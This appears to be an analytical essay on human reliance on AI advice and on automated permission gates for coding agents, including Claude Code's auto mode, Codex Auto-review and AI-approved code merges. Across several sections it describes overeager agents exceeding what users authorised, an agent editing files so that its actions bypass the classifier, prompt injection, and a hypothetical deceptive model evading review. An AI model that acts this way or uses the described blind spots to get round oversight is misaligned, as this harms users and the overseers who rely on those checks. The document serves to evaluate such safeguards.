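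Participants followed 76% of the correct verdicts but only 43% of the wrong ones, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used the guidance strategically. But people who ignored the guidance would have produced a similar pattern. At the paper's baseline accuracy of 67%, which comes from an earlier group, they would agree with 67% of the correct verdicts and 33% of the wrong ones. Compared with this baseline, correct guidance raised accuracy by about 9 points and wrong guidance lowered it by about 10. Participants seem to have given good and bad advice roughly equal weight, and the two effects cancelled out.

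In one study, people with less negative attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when they had AI guidance. The researchers found no such link among people with human guidance, but they analysed the two groups separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct test would. A separate scale of positive attitudes towards AI did not predict performance.

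Participants also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with only about 50 of the 80 verdicts. A company may therefore learn little by asking its reviewers how much they depend on a model.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants. People overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, which is the opposite of automation bias. But they also followed advice selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. In a task about teachers' contracts, as Romeo and Conti describe it, participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a Dutch teacher with a similar score. A manager who looked only at how often such a team overrode the system might be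 reassured, even though the team's checking would protect some people much better than others. Two further studies in the review, by Selten and colleagues (2023) and by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), also found that people favour advice that confirms what they already think, and neither found automation bias.

Experts can also trust a model too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two can overlap. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. This favours a gate that decides some cases alone and escalates the rest, provided that the person reviewing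 an escalated case judges it independently.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians across four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but in the study of MRI scans the clinicians strongly tended to stick to their first opinion. In the formula, a reviewer who trusts the gate too little raises r, the share of correctly stopped items that the reviewer releases.

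Deference and distrust may both depend on what people have come to expect. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may reject its advice even when it performs better than they do. The Lancaster guidance was wrong half the time, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts. People may filter advice better when they are often reminded that it could be wrong. But these experiments also differed in task, participants and stakes, so comparing them can't settle the question. Reviews can't easily settle it either, because the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti collected measure reliance in different ways, and the terms "bias" and "complacency" are used interchangeably.

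### Which remedies work

The cheapest remedy is a warning. Vicente and Matute tested two versions. Their first experiment told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. The second and third gave a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In each experiment, participants first worked with the AI's advice and then without it. The table gives their error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong:

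| Experiment | What participants read about AI errors | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

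The general warning appeared to cut errors by almost half in the second experiment. When Vicente and Matute repeated it in the third, it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. It may have helped after the advice stopped, since the group that had read the warning no longer did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. A reviewer at a gate, however, has to catch errors while looking at the AI's judgment.

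The last column also shows that bad advice can keep affecting people's decisions after they stop receiving it. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning still made about four times as many errors as the control group after it was switched off. If a company removes a faulty gate and goes back to human decisions, some of its staff may have learned to make the same mistakes.

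Romeo and Conti review a study of hiring decisions (Kupfer et al., 2023) in which telling people about possible errors made them check more, and people who checked more made better decisions. Emphasising people's responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked. This should worry organisations whose main safeguard is to put a named person in charge of each approval.

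A popular alternative is to show reviewers explanations of the machine's judgments, in the hope that they will notice when its reasons are bad. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this by asking 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got no help. Others got recommendations, with or without explanations, from a language model that was right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but received no recommendation.

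Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have seen no problem. Benk and Miller therefore used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. The criterion is c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of real themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes the person accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts weaker evidence.

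Recommendations lowered the decision criterion c by 0.19 compared with no help, and adding explanations lowered it by 0.34. Suppose a reviewer accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones. If c fell by 0.34 and the reviewer's ability stayed the same, they would accept about 63% of real themes and 25% of false ones, an increase of about 60% in false themes accepted. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those with no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who only saw a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from the shift, although Benk and Miller tested members of the public, not professionals.

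Most studies in the 2025 review are no more encouraging about explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested several types of explanation, and none significantly improved people's ability to spot wrong recommendations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing if the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to check it.

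*Judging before seeing the output* has better support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with several designs that made people think before relying on the AI, including one that required an initial decision before showing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with explanations, and people did about as well with them when the AI was right. Participants trusted and liked the designs less because they took more effort to use. Agudo and colleagues (2024) also found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging were much more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

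Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer can also cause errors. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that medical readers who judged first sometimes clung to their initial opinion when the AI disagreed. When it agreed, they sometimes trusted it too much in later cases. Showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy in that study, although it also made wrong advice more influential. Whether judging first is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much worse its errors are than the reviewer's. Judging first would also be hard to use for permission prompts, because a programmer who had to assess fifty commands an hour before seeing the software's verdict would have little time for other work.

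Training looks more promising when it improves knowledge of the subject than when it covers AI in general. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that, among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds with AI support, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept wrong recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and more than people with very little or extensive knowledge did. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, told Monash Business School that people need to see "specifically how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The team is developing a training programme based on this idea but has not yet reported results. Putting known errors into the queue might serve a similar purpose, because reviewers would have reason to expect that the next item could be wrong.

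*Lighter workloads* are the remedy that follows most directly from Parasuraman and Manzey's account of competing tasks. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that extra time helped people move away from an AI's initial suggestion, and Cao and colleagues (2023) found that shorter decision times made the suggestion more influential. But reducing multitasking would not be enough, since Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found automation bias among people with a single task, especially where the machine's output was hard to verify. The sessions in Anthropic's study also suggest a limit. Even if a company rotated its reviewers so often that every prompt came early in a session, reviewers who performed as the testers did would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

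## Gates on the actions of AI agents

Because users approve almost everything a coding agent asks to do, Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model approve commands in the user's place. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April.

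### One command through auto mode

In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

In auto mode, much of what an agent does never reaches the classifier. The tools for searching code and reading files are on a fixed safe list because they can't change anything. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without a check.

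The delete command runs in the shell, the text interface to the operating system, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. A command that passes this stage runs immediately. If the command is flagged, the same model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Here the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible, so the second stage should block it.

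The agent then receives a denial instead of the command's result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which remote ones to remove. A false block therefore usually leads to just one retry. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies the action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, so a technical fault causes a false block rather than a false pass.

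Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands, and these take effect before the classifier runs. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule, often one broad enough to approve any Python program. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would otherwise let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

### What the classifier does not see

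The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad deletion, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might accept the argument. Benk and Miller similarly found that people required less evidence before agreeing with a model that explained itself. Anthropic withholds the results because they may include text written by strangers to redirect the agent.

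The company compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the command results, it missed more of the real dangerous actions it was tested on. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results also prevents the classifier from checking some of the agent's choices. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may look up the running jobs and cancel the one with the closest name. The classifier receives the name but not the list, so it can't check who owns the job. Anthropic therefore has the classifier treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic has also begun to give the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects independently of the agent. For instance, before a command that could discard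 unsaved changes, the classifier receives a report on whether there are any.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's record, so every task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

### Why repeated denials stop the agent

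Letting the agent continue after a denial prevents one false block from ending hours of work, but it also gives the agent more chances to carry out a dangerous plan. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did in Anthropic's March test, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 43% over three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 98% over twenty. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that switches to a safer method isn't repeating the attempt, but unlimited retries would still weaken the gate.

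Auto mode returns control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit stops an agent that keeps trying the same forbidden action, and the second also covers an agent whose denied attempts come between harmless commands. In March, Anthropic presented the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want, but its documentation now attributes most repeated blocks to the classifier's lack of information about the systems at the user's company. In that case, the user can approve the legitimate action and let auto mode resume.

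When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In March, such runs ended when they reached a limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so reaching the limit no longer stops the agent from trying again.

### The cost of fewer false blocks

In March, Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. In the *overeager* actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

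| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add any. For every 10,000 legitimate actions, it reduces false blocks from 850 to 40. But it also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, and roughly triples the share of data leaks that get through.

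The value of this tradeoff depends on what share of actions are dangerous, which Anthropic does not give. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and the second stage caught dangerous actions at the same rate as the overeager ones, it would prevent nearly 800 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it let through. That might be a good tradeoff for commands whose effects users can reverse, but a poor one for a command that could publish a customer database.

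The 17% figure is also very uncertain, because it represents only nine misses among 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%.

That interval accounts only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those might also be harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, so its 6.6% is probably better than it would be on new cases.

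In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. It could also treat one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

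Anthropic's documentation currently says that to consent to a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" does not clear a block, because it doesn't name the branch that the agent would overwrite. An approval normally covers only one action. For data leaks, Anthropic has instructed the classifier to refuse even when the user agrees, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule still depends on the classifier detecting that a command would leak data.

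### Two outside tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests about deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests name an exact target, while others only hint at one, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Fixed rules determined which items each request authorised the agent to act on, and the test also included similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

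Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the requests in an isolated environment and attempted 253 changes. Another Claude model compared each change with the list of authorised items. A human who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44.

| Type of change | Unsafe changes | Missed | Safe changes | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
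| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Chance cannot explain the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17%, since the 95% interval for AmPermBench runs from 74% to 87%.

Some of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual tool for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files instead. Those lists were inside the project folder, so auto mode allowed the edits. In many real projects, editing such a list would change nothing outside the project, but some companies control their live systems through such files. Anthropic skips these edits because users can reverse them through version control, but that reason is much weaker if another program acts on the file before the user reverses the edit.

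Excluding the unchecked edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%, so most of the gap seems to come from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions had gone far enough for somebody to object, whereas an unsafe command in AmPermBench could differ from a safe one by a single letter in a job's name. The classifier did not receive the information it needed to tell the jobs apart. At launch, it also ran on Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the agent in this test, so the two may have misread some requests in the same way.

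Ji and colleagues say that their figure and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, and AmPermBench does not show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. But its results raise doubts about two of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode is designed to block, which involve a vague request to clean up branches and an instruction to "cancel my job". On the corresponding tasks, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe changes to jobs. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 requests with auto mode and 38 without any gate. It attempted each request only once per setting, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

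A command's effects can also be unclear from its text. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project has stored under that name. These might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. The classifier can assess the instructions if the agent has just written them, because they appear in the agent's record. If they were already in the project, the classifier receives only the command.

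For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which one of the project's own tools destroyed a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. In Claude Code with auto mode, 64 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in damage, and the gate blocked a necessary command in four of the harmless twins. The researchers used a model from OpenAI as the gate's classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so these numbers do not measure Anthropic's product. But no classifier can tell a harmful command from its harmless twin if it receives identical text for both. Wu and colleagues propose running each command in a sandbox before approving it.

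### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

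This does not establish that auto mode prevented harm. Users chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because they were working on something risky. Users of the two modes may also have differed in skill or in how clearly they wrote their requests. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because its sessions may run longer and give the agent more opportunities to cause damage.

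The comparison is harder still because the rates cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including 63 that involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in each mode. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally harmful. Anthropic gives no session counts for either mode, so a reader can't rule this out. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

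Anthropic also cites Gusto, a payroll company where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all legitimate, would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto would have to check a sample of its denials to know whether they were useful.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. By default, it can edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access. In auto-review, a second agent decides whether to approve Codex's requests to go beyond these limits, for example to reach a website or change a file elsewhere on the computer. It does not check actions within the limits.

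*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's own use of auto-review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

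To estimate how often Auto-review blocks acceptable requests, OpenAI ran it on requests that its employees had approved in March. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Counting the other 0.9% as false blocks assumes that the employees were always right, but some may have approved requests without reading them, so a few of the denials may have been correct.

OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. That is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic tested on real actions. OpenAI's figure also leaves out harm inside the sandbox, because actions there never reach Auto-review. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests would not have reached it for this reason.

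OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives much of what Anthropic withholds:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and other actions not already allowed | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Not shown | Shown, apart from hidden reasoning |
| Results of earlier commands | Not shown | Relevant ones shown |
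| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

A reviewer that can see or look up a list of jobs is more likely to notice that the agent picked someone else's job, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands without the user's consent, but do not say whether the additional material was the reason. They also warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or act entirely inside the sandbox.

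When Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for a single retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if OpenAI's policy does not let users override that kind of denial. In these cases, the user's approval is advice to the reviewer, which reverses the usual arrangement.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist *prompt injection*, instructions planted in outside material to redirect an agent. According to Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no gate, so the Claude result reflects the models' own resistance far more than the classifier. For the OpenAI model, the attacks' success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to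 5.83% with Auto-review, which is better evidence that a gate helped. Trajectory Labs had developed the attempts against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Fixed limits and human review

When auto mode launched, the software developer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature". The same model may block a command once and allow it the next time, so no number of successful tests can guarantee the next result. Willison would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August, after Anthropic published its study of testers, he accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still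 got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the classifier decides. If the agent cannot reach a confidential file outside the sandbox, it cannot leak that file even when the classifier misjudges a command. Fixed limits can also spare users many decisions, and Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, a sandbox cannot distinguish a deletion the user wanted from an unwanted one if both happen inside it, so the two safeguards work best together. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls auto mode one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", so the company largely agrees with Willison here.

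Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every command. A user who leaves routine commands to auto mode and personally approves only changes to live systems would face far fewer prompts and could spend longer on each, so the advice can make sense even after the company's study of 1,053 testers.

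Claude Code users can set a rule that requires their approval for particular commands, or one that forbids those commands outright. Telling the agent "don't push" is less reliable. The classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block, but it has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, and Claude Code may have removed it while condensing a long session.

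## Gates on code merges

Much of what coding agents write reaches users only after a merge, and most software companies already checked code at that point. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the pull request, its page for discussing a proposed change, launched in 2008 with a merge button that stayed inactive until another developer approved. This works like a gate, except that a person decides each case. The reviewer looks for bugs and suggests better designs, and developers tend to write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their code.

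AI has given reviewers far more to read. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the number of lines per human-merged change rose 106%. If both figures describe the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within a day is falling and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Reviewers under that pressure may approve changes without reading them. Phamous and colleagues found that over half of the human approvals in Vercel's largest codebase had no comments, and that reviewers approved 18% of changes in under five minutes. They conclude that mandatory review "was already theater". As with Claude Code's permission prompts, though, these approvals may only mean that most changes were fine, and five minutes is enough to review a one-line fix. Neither figure measures the mistakes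 that code authors avoid because they expect someone to read their work.

### RADAR's checks in order

Suppose an engineer at Meta saves a prompt that tells a coding agent to find and delete unused code. Meta calls such a prompt a runbook. When the agent proposes a deletion, RADAR first checks where the change came from, because each kind of source has its own entry requirements:

| Source of the change | What the source needs first | Language model reviews each change | Usual risk threshold |
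|---|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | Approval of the script itself | No | None |
| Script that uses a language model | Approval of its configuration | Yes | 20th percentile |
| Runbook | 60 days without a severe incident, few reverts, few human rejections | Yes | 20th percentile, or 50th with a strong record |
| Engineer | Suitable role and an on-call team | Yes | 5th percentile |

RADAR next applies fixed rules that send a change to a person if it touches open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or anything that needs extra reviews. A learned model then scores the change for risk, and a threshold at the 20th percentile admits only the lowest-scoring fifth of changes.

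If the deletion passes, a language model reads the code itself. It sorts each part of the change into safe types, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. RADAR requires a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person. Automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. The deletion then waits for a set delay, during which anyone can reject it, and merges if nobody does.

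Adams and colleagues do not report how often anyone uses that delay to object. RADAR reviewed about 25,000 changes on its busiest day, so a given change may well merge without anyone opening it. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which offers stronger protection because it limits how many changes from one bad prompt can merge before somebody notices.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds for these checks. One has relaxed its thresholds for bots so much that it effectively bypasses the risk score and relies on the language model.

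The first check depends heavily on trusting the source. PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, announced a plan to copy RADAR but limit it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. Its developers explained that RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". By November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the copy was approving maintainers' own changes. Meta excludes open-source code from RADAR, so RADAR's results provide little evidence of how well the method works on a public project.

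### What Meta's ratios compare

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its *revert rate*, the share of merged changes that engineers later undo, is one third of the rate for other changes, and that its rate of severe incidents is one fiftieth of theirs. If other changes still caused severe incidents at Meta's 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes.

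These ratios can't show that RADAR is as good as a human reviewer, because it merges only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Sorting changes by risk can separate safe ones from risky ones well on its own. In Meta's 2023 test data, where all changes went through ordinary peer review, the half with lower risk scores had an incident rate less than a fifth that of the other half. RADAR adds several more filters, so the changes it merges should have an even lower rate, whether or not its reviewing helps.

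A gate could do worse than human reviewers and still look good when its revert rate is compared with the rate for ordinary changes. Suppose engineers revert 3% of ordinary changes, but only 0.5% of low-risk changes that a colleague has reviewed. If a gate took over the low-risk changes and their revert rate rose to 1%, reverts among them would double, but the rate would still be one third of the rate for ordinary changes.

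The entry rules for runbooks widen the gap. A runbook that causes a severe incident or too many reverts loses its eligibility, so RADAR's later changes come from sources with good records. The precaution is sensible, but it means Meta partly selects changes by the same measures it uses to judge the result.

A fair test would take changes that had passed every check, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes at random. Their closest evidence to such a test is a footnote about experts who examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This counts in RADAR's favour because faults usually look easier to spot in hindsight, but the footnote covers only severe incidents and relies on the judgment of Meta's own experts.

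Adams and colleagues calculate the ratios over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. If none of those were ever merged, they could not have caused a revert or an incident, so including them lowers the rates. Among the merged changes alone, the revert rate would then be about 54% of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about 1/31. If people later merged some of the 204,000, the ratios partly reflect human review.

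During the rollout, Meta raised the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of changes that could pass this check. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%, but the paper gives no earlier rate for comparison. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold did not make merges less safe. Their evidence is the same pair of ratios, which pool changes from before and after the threshold increase, so a reader cannot tell whether the newly admitted changes caused far more trouble than the safest quarter.

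Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%", which can't be right as written because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review.

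### Vercel's staged rollout

Vercel's evidence is more informative than Meta's overall ratios because Vercel compared changes that a model had placed in the same risk group. A language model reads the code, title and description of each change to Vercel's largest codebase and labels the change high or low risk. High risk covers areas such as payments and security, while low risk covers styling, documentation and similar work. Whatever label the model gives, changes to 100 or more files count as high risk, and changes to certain protected files need a human reviewer.

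The label describes the kind of change, so code labelled low risk can still have bugs. The model labelled 92% of security changes as high risk. Some of the other 8% may have been harmless, but any that were not could merge without anyone reading them unless they touched protected files.

During the silent phase of Vercel's rollout, engineers spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. In the second phase, labels were visible and came with reasons and a link for reporting mistakes. In the third, low-risk changes could merge without human review. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes a commercial product that similarly begins in a "dry run", where it only comments what it would have decided.

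The first two phases can expose wrong labels while people still review everything. They can't show what happens once authors know that nobody has to read their work, so the third phase needed its own protection. Before the test, Vercel set three *stopping rules*, conditions that would end it:

- The revert rate rises above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%.
- Rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version of the live site, exceed 7.2 a week.
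- The team turns against the system.

Setting such limits in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, but the revert limit was very loose for low-risk work. Even if Vercel had applied it only to the unreviewed changes, about 34 of the eventual 671 could have needed reverting before the test stopped.

None of them did. Engineers reverted 0 of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that had a reviewer, or 0.39%. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference", which is true but partly because the test was too small to measure one. The table shows how likely a clean result would have been at different true revert rates:

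| True revert rate of unreviewed changes | Chance of no reverts among 671 |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (Vercel's usual rate for all changes) | 0.001% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.39% (reviewed low-risk changes) | 7% |
| 0.1% | 51% |

The result rules out a revert rate near Vercel's usual 1.7% for unreviewed changes. With no reverts, the Wilson formula used earlier for auto mode simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which gives an upper limit of 0.57%. That is still above the 0.39% for reviewed changes, which is based on only two reverts, so the true rate for reviewed changes could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.4%. Unreviewed changes could be safer than reviewed ones, equally safe, or several times as likely to need a revert.

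Rare faults could also matter at Vercel's volume. The codebase receives over 400 changes a week, and 58% now merge without a human reviewer. If one in 1,000 of those merges caused a serious failure, Vercel would have one roughly every month, but a test of 671 changes would include no such failure about half the time.

The reviewed group was not a random sample either. Vercel calls it a control group, but it makes up 43% of the low-risk changes, the same share for which engineers voluntarily sought a review. Engineers may have requested reviews for the changes that worried them most. Even if the groups had been alike, two reverts distributed at random among all 1,184 changes would both have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

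The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had labelled high risk. A person reviewed, approved and merged it. Phamous and colleagues argue from this case that the model caught the danger and the human let it through. The model was right to send the change to human review, but its label covers whole categories of work, so it doesn't show that the model found the fault.

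Vercel's reviewers may have become better at spotting problems. After the switch, each reviewed about five changes a week instead of 13, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. A lighter workload may explain the rise, but reviewers had also begun to see the model's reasons for calling a change risky, which could have prompted them to mention security. The share of high-risk changes they approved with little apparent scrutiny barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

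### AI approval and AI authorship

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets AI approve over 19% of its code changes with no human reviewer. Its system divides a review among several agents, including one that checks whether the code matches the stated purpose and another that looks for logic errors. The system refuses large changes, which encourages engineers to submit smaller ones.

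Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* presents results for AI approval alongside results for AI-written code, but they answer different questions:

| What Intercom measured | Result |
|---|---|
| AI approval, pilot of over 100 changes | No reverts |
| AI writing and approval, first four weeks of wider use | 497 changes, no revert rate given |
| Backend code by author | 0.53% reverted if AI wrote it, 5.39% if a person did |
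| Frontend code by author | 0.22% reverted if AI wrote it, 2.00% if a person did |

Only the pilot reports how many AI-approved changes were reverted. If AI-approved changes had a true revert rate of 2.00%, the same as for human-written frontend code, a pilot of 100 changes would still have no reverts about 13% of the time.

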